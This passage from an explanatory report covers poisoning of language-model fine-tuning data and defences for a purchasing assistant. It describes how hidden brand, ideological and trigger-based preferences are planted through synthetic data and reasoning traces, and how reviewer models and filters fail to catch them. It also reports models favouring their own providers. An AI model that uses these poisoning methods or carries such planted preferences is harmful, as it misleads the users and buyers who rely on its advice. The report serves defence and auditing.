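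The students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. After training, the researchers asked each one to name its favourite religion, leader or country. Students trained on clean data almost never named the target, while nearly all those trained on poisoned data named it far more often. Earlier similar attacks had failed when the teacher and student were different models, but data written by Gemma-3 also changed GPT-4.1's answers. The strength of the effect was hard to predict. In further tests with smaller datasets, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96 per cent of the time and Gemma-4-12B only 6 per cent.

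Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the data:

- a control that deleted a random 10 per cent of the examples
- two filters for unusual word frequencies, one of them tuned on a clean version of the same dataset
- a reviewer model, GPT-5.1-mini, that looked for suspicious themes
- the same reviewer with a full description of the attack, including the target
- paraphrasing of every answer by another model
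- four statistical methods that look for outliers or clusters in numerical representations of the text
- a classifier trained on real poisoned examples for the same four targets

They first checked some of these on cruder poisoned data. The word filter and the reviewer each caught every example that contained a nonsense trigger word, "BadMagick". When the reviewer knew what the attack was, it also caught every example in a dataset designed to give a model Hitler's persona and in another built around Israeli dishes. The word filter caught the Hitler examples but none of the examples about Israeli dishes. In a separate test, GPT-5 was given the codebook for a hidden code and identified all 1,035 coded answers in a mix that also held 1,035 ordinary ones, with no false alarms.

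The same tools failed to detect the hidden preferences. The reviewer that knew the target flagged between 1.4 and 5.8 per cent of the poisoned examples. When the target was the United Kingdom, one flagged example asked for two examples of a liquid, and the teacher had answered "Tea. Rain." The word filters flagged 4 to 5 per cent, about the same share as in clean data.

Here is how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after training on the data that four of the defences left behind.

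| Target | Random 10% deleted | Reviewer told the target | Every answer paraphrased | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

The reviewer's poor result is unsurprising, because GPT-5.1-mini had already removed whatever it could recognise when the researchers built the dataset. The paraphrasing and the classifier are better tests. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from paraphrasing as marginal, but in this student it cut the average from 60 to about 33 per cent. The apparent increase for the United Kingdom could be chance, since there were only 50 questions per target. Even after paraphrasing, the average is still far above the clean model's rate, so a company that paraphrased everything would still have a biased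 model and no sign that anything had been wrong.

It is unclear how much this should worry the owner of a purchasing assistant. Unless the researchers stated otherwise, every example in these datasets was poisoned, and the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data. A version with a trigger survived both the reviewer and the paraphrasing with half its examples clean, but that does not show that ten altered pairs in 1,000 would have the same effect. The realistic danger is a dataset that comes entirely from one teacher model. The tests also measured sentiment, such as which country a model named as its favourite, and that differs considerably from choosing a supplier on price and lead time.

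### A statistical screen for a suspected bias

In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) had teacher models assume a social stereotype, such as that poor people are lazy, while writing stories and code. A keyword filter and a reviewer model then removed everything that alluded to the group in question. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the remaining data still raised the share of its free-form answers that GPT-4o judged to be biased, by 26 percentage points for a stereotype about religion, 50 for one about race and 62 for one about poverty. Screening a whole dataset at once has had some success with hidden preferences.

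The screen relies on the idea that answers written under the influence of a statement should become more probable when a model reads that statement first. For a request xᵢ, its answer yᵢ and a statement s of the suspected bias, the shift is

wᵢ = log p(yᵢ | s, xᵢ) − log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The shift for a single example means little, but an average over thousands can reveal a consistent bias. Cho and colleagues repeated the calculation with 20 control sentences of the same form about harmless subjects, including one that described volcanoes as powerful and unpredictable. They flagged a dataset if its average shift for the suspected bias was more than three standard deviations above the average for the controls.

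This screening flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six datasets biased on religion, five of six on race, three of six on poverty and one of six on gender. It worked best where the student model had picked up the bias most strongly. With only 12 neutral datasets, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22 per cent.

Someone has to name the bias in advance, which Cho and colleagues treat as a serious limitation. It may be a mild one for a purchasing assistant, since the company could test a sentence praising each of its four suppliers. Choosing the scoring model is a bigger problem, because a model from another family produced false alarms on neutral data. Each model in the study therefore scored data it had generated itself. A buyer would need to know which model generated a dataset, and that model should be named in the provenance record.

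Nobody appears to have tried the screen on brands. A little-known supplier may be difficult to promote through poisoned fine-tuning data in the first place. When Cho and colleagues reversed the stereotypes, for example by having the teacher assume that poor people are diligent, the effect fell to between 2 and 5 percentage points. They suggest that fine-tuning mainly amplifies associations that a model already has from pre-training, and a model probably has very few associations with a regional maker of adhesives compared with a household name.

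The effect also depends on the kind of request. Cho and colleagues found no meaningful effect from mathematics problems, and weaker effects from code than from stories. Draganov and colleagues found that training on 5,000 of the most open-ended requests made a student name Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than a fifth for 5,000 moderately open-ended ones. A company that has to use answers from an unfamiliar teacher would be safer using its answers to mathematics problems than its essays.

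### Human review

One person reading a pair a minute could finish the purchasing assistant's 1,000 pairs in about 17 hours, but a dataset of 52,000 would take nearly 870 hours. None of these studies measured how well people detect a planted preference. Draganov and colleagues looked through their own samples and thought they seemed harmless, but ran no formal test with human reviewers.

Reading a random sample would be a poor use of time. If a reviewer picks 100 of the 1,000 pairs, there is about a 35 per cent chance that the sample will include none of the ten altered ones, and any it does include will look fine on its own. It would be better to compare one writer's recommendations with each other, because 15 out of 20 for A is hard to overlook.

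The company can also hide the suppliers' names in the contractor's 60 recommendations and have an experienced buyer make each choice again from the request and the company's ratings. This takes an hour or two and exposes any pair whose answer contradicts the ratings. The buyer's choices also provide an expected share for each supplier, to compare with the count. The buyer should have no connection to any of the four suppliers.

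### What screening catches and what it misses

| Kind of poison | Most promising check | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A strange trigger word | Word frequencies | Caught every example in one test |
| Openly harmful answers | A reviewer model | Good, though from very small samples |
| Advertisements added to other tasks | Written rules for each task | Untested, but general filters failed |
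| A skewed choice among acceptable suppliers | Counts by source, writer and type of goods | Ordinary statistics, if the records exist |
| A preference carried by unrelated answers | A statistical screen for a named bias | Caught 15 of 24 datasets, with no test on brands |

Screening is worth doing because some checks take little effort and catch careless attackers. It is weakest for kinds of request that have few examples in the dataset. Suppose the contractor's editor had altered only five pairs, all about packaging and spread over the three writers. A would then have 20 of the contractor's 60 recommendations and 15 of the dataset's 40 packaging recommendations, which are 1.5 and 1.8 standard deviations above the expected counts. Neither count would attract attention, but the data would push the assistant towards recommending A for 37.5 per cent of packaging requests instead of 25 per cent.

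## Keeping datasets separate to limit the damage

Some poisoned pairs will get through any screening, so a company also needs to limit how far their influence spreads. It can do this through dataset separation, which means keeping data from different sources or for different purposes apart in storage, training and testing. Separation can help even when nobody knows which pairs are bad, provided the company knows where each pair came from.

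### Three kinds of separation

If the company keeps the contractor's batch, the staff's pairs and the public dataset separate, it can measure how each one affects the model and drop one without touching the others.

Separating datasets by purpose or customer limits whom a biased pair can affect. Suppose a software company sells the purchasing assistant to ten customers and trains one shared model on ratings from all their buyers. A buyer at one customer who takes commission from supplier A could shift the advice that the other nine receive. If each customer has its own adapter, the buyer's ratings affect only their own employer. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) describes a similar design in which a separate part of the model, called an expert, learns from each group's data, and the system activates only the experts that the user has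 permission to use. OWASP also recommends separate fine-tuning datasets for different uses, mainly to improve accuracy. The drawback is that each adapter has less data to learn from.

Taking test data from a separate source keeps the contractor's bias out of the test. If the company tested its assistant on recommendations held back from the contractor's batch, 42 per cent of the "correct" answers would name A, so an assistant that recommended A 42 per cent of the time would look perfect. Keeping the test from the contractor also helps, because a contractor who knows that it contains no packaging requests can alter the packaging recommendations without the test detecting it.

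The NSA guidance, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) co-wrote and also published, advises dividing data into non-overlapping training, development and evaluation sets. This is necessary but not enough, because a random split of the purchasing dataset would put some of the altered pairs in each set.

### From arrival to training

The contractor should upload its batch to a quarantine area that no training program can read. The data manager checks the files there against their provenance record and runs the screening. OWASP recommends this sort of isolation for unverified data, along with technical controls that stop a model from reaching sources it isn't meant to use.

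Two people then decide whether to admit the batch, and at least one of them should have no dealings with suppliers. They record which version they admitted, which checks it passed and what the company may use it for. They could admit the contractor's summaries and reject its recommendations. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise against storing suspicious data, but a company that suspects fraud will want to keep the rejected batch as evidence. It can store the files where no training program can reach them.

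Access depends on a person's role:

| Role | Quarantined batches | Admitted data | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Upload only | None | None |
| Data manager | Read, admit or reject | Add new versions, never overwrite | None |
| Engineer who trains the model | None | Read | Total scores only |
| Owner of the test set | None | Read | Read and write |

The engineer sees only total scores because even a well-intentioned person who knows the individual questions may write training pairs to suit them. The owner of the test set can read the admitted data to check that it contains no test questions. The owner should write the test questions or commission them from someone who supplies no training data.

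The database of admitted data should carry a digital signature, and the training program should check the signature before every run. If the check fails, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database. This guards against tampering by the company's own staff as well as by outsiders.

The company could then train one adapter for each purpose. Software would load the recommendation adapter when a buyer asks for a supplier and the summary adapter when a buyer pastes in a quotation. One adapter for each source is harder to use, because several sources may be relevant to the same request. *FlexOlmo* (2025) combines model parts that different data owners trained separately. With three parts active, it needs about 2.5 times as much computation as an ordinary model to answer.

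*FlexOlmo* also lets owners keep their data and share only the trained weights. That is attractive for a hospital with confidential records, but a company buying training data should be wary of this arrangement because it can't count the recommendations in a dataset it has never seen.

Many companies will probably merge the admitted data and train a single adapter. Storing the datasets separately then does not confine a bias, but it still lets the company find out which source caused the bias.

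### Leaving out one source at a time

In a leave-one-source-out comparison, the company trains one model on all its data and another without the contractor's batch, then gives both models the same recommendation requests. The difference in A's share is an estimate of the bias the batch causes, which the company can get without knowing which pairs are poisoned.

Suppose the staff wrote 144 of the 240 recommendations, 36 of them for A, and the public dataset has 36, nine of them for A. If each model matched its training data exactly and couldn't tell the requests apart, these would be the results:

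| Left out | Recommendations remaining | Naming A | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 240 | 70 | 29.2% |
| Contractor's batch | 180 | 45 | 25.0% |
| Staff's pairs | 96 | 34 | 35.4% |
| Public dataset | 204 | 61 | 29.9% |
| Writer W-04's pairs | 220 | 65 | 29.5% |
| Writer W-07's pairs | 220 | 55 | 25.0% |

Removing the contractor's batch lowers A's share by about four points, and removing only W-07's pairs lowers it by just as much. Removing the staff's pairs raises A's share, because the contractor's batch then makes up more of the remaining data.

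In practice, the company would need roughly 1,800 answers from each model to reliably detect a difference between 25 and 29.2 per cent. Two models trained on identical data can also differ by chance, for example because the data was in a different order, so the company should train each version several times. As a control, it could train a model without 60 recommendations and 190 other pairs chosen at random from the staff's data, to measure how much removing that much data of any kind changes A's share.

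Counting names in the dataset takes less work and should come first. But the comparison can detect a preference that counting would miss, such as one carried by answers that never mention A. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, thousands of harmless-looking answers made a model favour Catholicism. Leaving out that batch would have revealed the effect.

A difference doesn't prove dishonesty, because the contractor may have written about goods for which A is the best supplier. The company should therefore compare A's share within each type of goods. Like any count of recommendations, this comparison can miss a trigger-based backdoor.

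### A vote among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a way to separate data that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The method, now often called shard-and-aggregate, divides a dataset into non-overlapping shards and trains a separate model on each. All the models answer every request, and the system returns the most common answer.

Adding or removing one example changes only one shard, and therefore at most one vote. The guarantee assumes the worst, that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of its shard's vote. Moving that vote from the winner to the runner-up cuts the winner's lead by two. If V₁ is the winner's number of votes and V₂ the runner-up's, the result is safe against k changes when

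V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

Suppose 21 models vote on a request, with 14 choosing B and 7 choosing A. B leads by 7, or 2 × 3 + 1, so k, the number of changed examples its win can withstand, is 3. Three changed examples could narrow the vote to 11–10, which B still wins, but a fourth could give A an 11–10 win.

The guarantee requires the company to assign each example to a shard by a fixed rule based only on the example itself, so that an attacker can't move other examples around. Levine and Feizi use a hash of the example's content. Training must also be repeatable, with a fixed order and fixed random numbers, or a clean shard's vote could change even if its data didn't.

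Rewriting a pair can change two shards, because its new hash may move it from one to another. B's 14–7 win would then be safe against only one rewritten pair. To avoid this, the company can hash only the request, so that a pair stays in the same shard when someone alters its answer. Levine and Feizi do something similar for images whose labels an attacker might change.

The guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes in the changed examples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) says the guarantee covers both attacks without a trigger and backdoors, as long as the backdoor depends on poisoned training data. But its strength varies greatly with the task. In recognising handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half the test images against more than 500 added or removed examples. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of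 small photographs, they could guarantee it for the same share against only nine. Each model learns from a small fraction of the data, so the models make more mistakes on harder tasks and their votes are closer.

There may be no defence much better than shard-and-aggregate. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, this method comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn as much as possible from each example. The constant could still be large enough to matter in practice.

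### Sharding by source

Ten altered pairs scattered at random over 21 shards would land in about eight of them on average, and in ten at most. An attacker who changed ten votes could turn B's 14–7 win into a 4–17 loss. Only a unanimous vote would be safe, because withstanding ten changed votes (k = 10) requires a lead of 21.

If the company puts all the contractor's pairs in one shard, the same ten pairs can change only one vote. The worst possible result is then 13–8, even if the contractor altered all 250 pairs.

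*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved the corresponding guarantee for federated learning, in which many participants help train a model while keeping their data to themselves. The method sorts participants into groups, trains a model for each group and combines the models' predictions by vote. If each participant belongs to one group, m dishonest participants can control at most m votes, however many examples each poisons. To prevent participants from choosing or changing their group, the system assigns it using a hash of a permanent user ID. In a test on handwritten digits, with 1,000 participants in 500 groups, the system was guaranteed to classify 81 per cent of images correctly even if 100 participants were dishonest.

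Deciding what counts as one source takes judgement. Giving each of the contractor's three writers a separate shard would give three votes to an editor who can alter all their work. A dishonest supplier might also sell data under several names. Cao and colleagues mention a similar problem with fake participants, such as thousands of simulated smartphones.

The purchasing company has only three sources, so a vote among them would have to be unanimous to be safe from one bad source. With five sources, a 4–1 result would also be safe. The company could make 21 shards by splitting its staff's pairs into 19 and putting the contractor's pairs and the public dataset in one shard each. But each staff shard would contain only about 32 pairs, including seven or eight recommendations, which is too few for a model to learn much about choosing suppliers.

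Voting also gives the least protection when the suppliers are equally good. Twenty-one unbiased models might split 6–5–5–5, in which case a single poisoned model could change the winner. If all the models share a preference from their base model, voting can strengthen it. Suppose each model independently picks A 40 per cent of the time and each of the other three suppliers 20 per cent of the time. A will then win the vote far more than 40 per cent of the time, because every model favours it. A company would do better to use the vote to identify suppliers that are clearly best for a request, and have a script choose at random when the result is close.

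### Guarantees for generated text

In a generated answer, changing an early token can affect everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker extended shard-and-aggregate to text generation in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (February 2026). Their models vote on each token, and all continue from the winner.

An output is stable if k changes to the training data cannot alter it. It is valid if k changes cannot produce a particular harmful output the defender named in advance. Validity is often easier to guarantee, and it is closer to what the company needs for its purchasing assistant.

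Suppose 21 models give nine votes to B, eight to C and two each to A and D. B leads by one, so a single changed example could let C win. Making A win is much harder, because an attacker has to take votes from both B and C. After four changes, A can have six votes, but B or C will still have at least seven. With a fifth change, A can win with seven votes to six each for B and C. The company can therefore guarantee that four changes won't make the assistant recommend A, but it can't guarantee that the assistant will still recommend B after even one.

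Ghitu and Wicker tested this defence on a task similar to choosing a supplier: an AI agent had to pick the right software tool for a request. They split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100, and trained a separate adapter for a 1-billion-parameter model on each shard. For the median request, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to make the system call a different tool. That is almost the maximum possible with 500 shards, so nearly all the models must have agreed.

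The system picked the right tool for 67 per cent of requests, compared with 40 per cent for the base model. A guarantee therefore protects a choice from tampering, but the choice may still be wrong. Ghitu and Wicker don't report the accuracy of one model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much the sharding reduced accuracy.

Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for the base model. Running them all at once would bring the delay back down but would need far more hardware. Training only the last three of the model's 16 layers made the system about six times faster, because the models could share the computation for the other 13. However, accuracy fell to 54 per cent and the median guarantee fell to 163 examples.

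A purchasing assistant could reduce computation by having 21 adapters vote only on the supplier's name and one model write the explanation. An attacker might still slant the explanation, but would have much less control over the choice of supplier.

### Voting against a brand attack

Ghitu and Wicker also tried voting against the attack from Fu and colleagues' *PoisonBench*, in which the trigger "What do you think?" makes a model mention a brand or political topic. They poisoned about 10 per cent of a preference dataset. They then compared one model trained on the whole dataset with 20 models that each trained on a shard and voted on every token. These are the increases in brand mentions over a clean model, in percentage points, when the trigger was present:

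| Base model | Brand | One model | Twenty voting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Tesla | 48.9 | 5.7 |
| OLMo-1B | Starbucks | 37.1 | 3.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | Tesla | 13.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma2-2B | Starbucks | 8.4 | 0.9 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Tesla | 31.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Starbucks | 11.9 | 0.2 |

Across all the brands and topics, the strongest attacks' success rates fell from 40–49 per cent to below 6 per cent. This is the best evidence so far that separation can reduce a planted brand preference in practice. The mathematical guarantee doesn't explain the drop, because twenty shards can protect against at most nine changed examples and the poison here was in every shard.

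One likely reason is that a brand name appears only if it wins a vote among the models. If only a third of them start to write "Tesla" at some point, the other two-thirds can outvote them. Voting should work well against an advertisement that most models would leave out, but less well when every answer has to name some supplier.

Shorter training may be another reason. To keep the total amount of training equal, Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each of the 20 for only 250. Models trained for a twentieth as long may have learned less of everything, including the poison. Testing one of the 20 on its own would help separate this effect from that of the vote, but Ghitu and Wicker don't report such a test.

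### Poison from an unrelated subject

A company that separates data by purpose might screen its recommendation data closely and accept everything else on trust. In *Thought-Transfer* (January 2026), Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues showed why that is dangerous. Chaudhari also led the Gibble experiments, but this attack used reasoning traces, the written working that some models produce before answering.

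The researchers started with a public dataset of 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and answers. They changed the traces for ten organic chemistry problems to also promote NordVPN, a service that hides a user's internet traffic, but left the questions and correct final answers unchanged. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the dataset and asked it 100 questions about online privacy, which the training data didn't cover. It recommended NordVPN in 69 per cent of its answers, while the original model never did.

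When the planted product was an invented chemistry textbook, the model recommended it in 79 per cent of answers about what to study and in no answers on other subjects. Planting a false claim was harder, perhaps because the pre-training data already contradicted it. The model overstated how anonymous a VPN makes its users in 22 per cent of answers.

Ordinary quality checks would have encouraged a company to use the dataset, because training on it raised the model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 78 to 88 per cent. The gain came from the dataset as a whole, not the poison, but the company would see only that the model had improved. In a related test, further fine-tuning on clean data lowered the attack's success rate only from 81 to 80 per cent.

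A search for company names in the chemistry traces would probably have found this poison. General filters did much worse. A reviewer model caught only 18 per cent of the poisoned traces in which the promotion blended smoothly into the reasoning, even at a threshold that wrongly flagged 14 per cent of clean traces.

Storing the chemistry data in its own folder would have made no difference, because the model still trained on all the data together. Separate adapters should help, since an assistant answering a question about privacy wouldn't load the chemistry adapter, although Chaudhari and colleagues didn't test this. Comparing models trained with and without each source could detect the effect, but only if the company asks for recommendations on subjects that the batch doesn't mention. A company with a purchasing assistant would therefore need to test whether even a batch of delivery-term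 explanations affects the choice of supplier.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

A trial model fine-tuned on a new batch alone may behave normally even if the batch is poisoned, so this test doesn't show that the batch is safe to admit. Clarke and colleagues used number lists to teach a model to answer a user called Michael in German, but the lists had no effect until they added clean ones.

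Another test held the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The model never answered in German when all the lists were clean or when all were poisoned. It did so most often, 58.7 per cent of the time, when 30 per cent were poisoned. A company that tested the poisoned lists separately would have approved them, then created the backdoor by mixing them with clean data.

The effect also occurs with data other than number lists. When the researchers trained a model on 600 bird names that are no longer in use, all given to a user named Michael, it rarely adopted a nineteenth-century manner in other conversations. After they added 20,000 modern bird names given to other users, it did so in 71.9 per cent of its answers to Michael.

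Their regression model gives the expected strength of the planted behaviour when the trigger is present as

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0, when the clean examples have nothing in common with the poisoned ones, to 1, when they are the same kind of task. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger than a.

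With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3 per cent for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises this to 76 per cent. The measured rates were 0 and 72 per cent. Clarke and colleagues chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the close match is not independent evidence for the model, but the formula shows why similar clean data matters. When they replaced the clean lists with general instruction data, the German disappeared.

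Adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise, could strengthen a preference tied to a feature that only the poisoned pairs have.

Sources often have such features by accident. For example, every request from the contractor might begin "Dear purchasing team", while the staff's requests begin with a product code. The assistant could then learn to favour A only for requests in the contractor's style, and a test written in the staff's style would miss the bias. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising templates and source tags before mixing data, though they haven't tested this. The company should therefore keep its source labels in the provenance record, outside the text that the model trains on.

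Leave-one-source-out comparisons can also mislead. In the German experiment, removing either the poisoned lists or the clean ones made the effect disappear. A company that saw a bias disappear when it left out its staff's pairs might therefore wrongly blame its staff. It should read the pairs from both sources before deciding who is responsible.

Fully separate training would have made this poison harmless, because the poisoned lists did nothing alone. But separation doesn't always prevent the damage. When Clarke and colleagues trained a different model, Gemma-3-4b-it, on 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, it answered Michael in German 74 per cent of the time in one run.

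### When only one source covers a task

None of these methods works well if the biased source is the only one for a task. Suppose the contractor had written every recommendation in the dataset. A model trained without its batch would keep the base model's preferences. It would differ from the model trained on the full dataset because of both the poison and everything the contractor had honestly taught about choosing suppliers, and the company couldn't separate the two effects.

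Voting would fail too, because one shard would contain all the recommendations. The other 20 models would contain no information about the company's suppliers beyond what was in the base model. If their votes overrode the contractor's model, the company would lose the knowledge it had paid for, but if the company used only that model for recommendations, the bias would remain.

The company can pay a second contractor to answer the same 60 requests. If the two batches favour different suppliers, the company can use its own supplier ratings to find out which batch is at fault. It should also ask both contractors who writes the pairs, because batches written by the same freelancer are not independent.

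## Testing the finished model for a skewed preference

Screening and separation deal with the data, but a company can also test the finished assistant by asking it for recommendations. General benchmarks won't reveal this kind of bias. In *PoisonForge*, Sun and colleagues found that poisoned models' scores on three benchmarks differed from the original models' by one percentage point on average and by no more than 3.4. The benchmarks use multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, law and everyday situations. None of the questions involves choosing between equally good suppliers, so an assistant could recommend the same supplier every time without lowering its score.

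### A paired test

A useful test gives the assistant a choice in which only the name could favour a supplier, then gives the same choice to a model that hasn't learned from the suspect data. For the purchasing assistant, it could work like this:

1. Collect realistic requests from the company's buyers, covering every type of goods. The contractor should have no part in this.
2. For each request, write four equally good quotations, with the same price, lead time and rating. Vary the wording a little, as real quotations do.
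3. Make four versions of the request by moving the suppliers' names along one place at a time, so that every name appears once on every quotation.
4. Start a new conversation for each version, with saved memories and web search turned off, and record which supplier the assistant recommends.
5. Put the same versions to the base model, or to a clean reference model trained without the suspect data, using the same settings.
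6. Subtract the reference model's share for each supplier from the assistant's share.

These are the four versions of one request:

| Version | First quotation | Second quotation | Third quotation | Fourth quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | D | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | B | C | D | A |

Suppose a model ignores names and always picks the second quotation. It will recommend B, A, D and C in turn, so each supplier gets 25 per cent. An auditor who ran only the second version would conclude that the model always favours A. The company should also shuffle the starting order between requests, so that A doesn't always come just before B.

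Models can strongly prefer products in certain positions on a page. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three commercial models choose from eight products in two rows of four. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right two. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5 per cent of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when the products were in a plain list.

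The company should write new quotations rather than reuse the suppliers' own. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) removed every brand and product name from real product pages, and models still guessed the right brand in 38 per cent of attempts. If the assistant can recognise A's usual phrases, putting B's name on A's quotation won't fully hide that A wrote it.

### Requests that resemble real ones

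A small change in the question can change which brand a model prefers. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, tested 102 models on 42 kinds of product and service. Asked to name a running shoe brand, the models most often said Nike. When asked to recommend one and then to say which they would pick, they most often chose Brooks. The most common answer changed in this way in 26 of the 42 categories. On average, a model gave its usual "name a brand" answer 89 per cent of the time when asked to name one again, but only 31 per cent when asked to pick. An auditor who asks the purchasing assistant to name a packaging supplier could therefore miss a bias that affects its advice.

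A model's choices also depend on the rest of its input. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four coding agents on small style choices, such as how to name the fields in a response. With no existing code to follow, the agents made the same default choices in 359 of 360 runs. When the existing code did the opposite, they followed it in 359 of 360 runs.

A purchasing assistant might behave similarly if a buyer's order history shows eight previous orders from B. A test without order history could then reveal a strong bias towards A that rarely affects this buyer but could affect a new one. The company should test requests with and without an order history and report the results separately.

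### How many answers the test needs

Suppose the clean model recommends A at a rate p₁ and the assistant at a rate p₂. The usual formula for the number of independent answers needed from each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 25 and 40 per cent, the part in square brackets is 0.1875 + 0.24 = 0.4275. Multiplying by 7.84 and dividing by 0.15², or 0.0225, gives about 150. For 25 and 30 per cent, the same calculation gives 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250.

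| A's share in the clean model | A's share in the assistant | Independent answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 150 |
| 25% | 35% | 325 |
| 25% | 30% | 1,250 |
| 25% | 27% | 7,500 |

Asking a model the same question 150 times measures its preference on that question only, even with random sampling. If the model always outputs its most probable token, it will usually give the same answer every time, and the auditor learns no more than from a single answer.

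In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) recommends running a small pilot to decide how many times to repeat each question. The number of repeats should be four times the variance between answers to the same question, divided by the variance between questions. With that many repeats, 80 per cent of the variation in the questions' averages reflects real differences between the questions rather than chance. In a dataset of 250 different questions, one or two answers to each were enough by this standard. In another, with five versions of a single question about gifts, the data were too noisy to determine how many repeats were needed.

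Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the method, since he is affiliated with a company that sells a product using it. He also had to withdraw the fixed numbers of repeats recommended in the first version of the paper, because they came from synthetic data. However, the case for asking more questions instead of repeating a few follows from ordinary statistics and doesn't depend on his results.

The purchasing company could write 150 different requests and run all four versions of each, giving 600 answers per model. Even if the four answers to a request gave no more information than one, the company would still have the equivalent of 150 independent answers. To detect a rise of five points with the same confidence, it would need about 1,250 requests. A language model could help write them, but rewording a request, such as changing "cardboard boxes" to "boxes made of cardboard", doesn't make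 a new one.

The company can calculate the difference in A's share for each request and average these differences. It can estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which means drawing 150 requests at random from the original 150, with repeats allowed, recalculating the average, and doing this several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of those averages gives a reasonable range for the true bias. All the answers to a request must stay together in each draw, or the range will be too narrow.

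If the assistant runs on someone else's online service, the company should test the assistant and the reference model in the same period and record their exact versions. Allouah and colleagues found that one update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row of products to the top and changed which products it chose most. An auditor who tested the reference model before such an update and the assistant after it could mistake the update's effect for a planted bias.

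### What ordinary models prefer

Models have many preferences that nobody seems to have planted. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings, reviews and ingredients. One had a real brand's name, and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

But an unknown brand needed only a small advantage to overcome this preference. Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand would win half of head-to-head choices if its rating were 0.075 stars higher or its price 7.3 per cent lower. With the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand beat the real one in 92 per cent of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 83 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22 per cent with Claude Sonnet.

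A test with identical quotations can make a slight preference look absolute. If A is a household name and the clean model already picks it every time, poisoned data can't raise its share, and the paired test won't detect the bias. The company can get around this by gradually lowering B's price until each model recommends B half the time. Suppose it takes a discount of 2 per cent with the clean model and 6 per cent with the assistant. The assistant then favours A more than the clean model does, by the equivalent of about 4 per cent of the price.

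Monaco and colleagues found a smaller effect with real product pages. They gave four models five pages to rank and changed only the brand and product names on one of them. The page had an average rank of 3.21 with its real names and fell to 3.65 with invented ones. A little-known real brand also ranked 0.19 places better than an invented one, but the more popular of two real brands had no clear advantage over the less popular one. These results may differ from the skincare results because the content of the pages gave the models other reasons to choose.

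In a separate audit, Monaco and colleagues collected 19,200 answers from three AI search engines to questions about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel in Italy. The most-searched fifth of brands on Google received 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions as the average brand. Turning web search on or off barely changed this gap. Some popular brands may deserve more recommendations because they are better, so the experiment with swapped names is stronger evidence of a preference for the name itself.

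Models that write code have strong preferences too. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for programs that needed an outside service, covering 30 kinds of use. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if a model uses all providers equally and close to 1 if it nearly always uses the same one. The median was 0.80, and the most common favourites were Google and Amazon. DeepSeek-V2.5 used a Google service in 98.6 per cent of its speech recognition programs. DeepSeek is a Chinese company with no obvious reason to promote Google, so even an extreme preference isn't good evidence of a commercial motive.

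In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour companies they are connected with. They couldn't obtain versions of the models without that connection, so they used as controls three models with no tie to any of the providers. For each task, they subtracted the controls' rate of choosing a provider from the connected model's rate. Six of the ten connected models favoured their own provider by a statistically significant amount. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the largest effect, at 18.8 percentage points.

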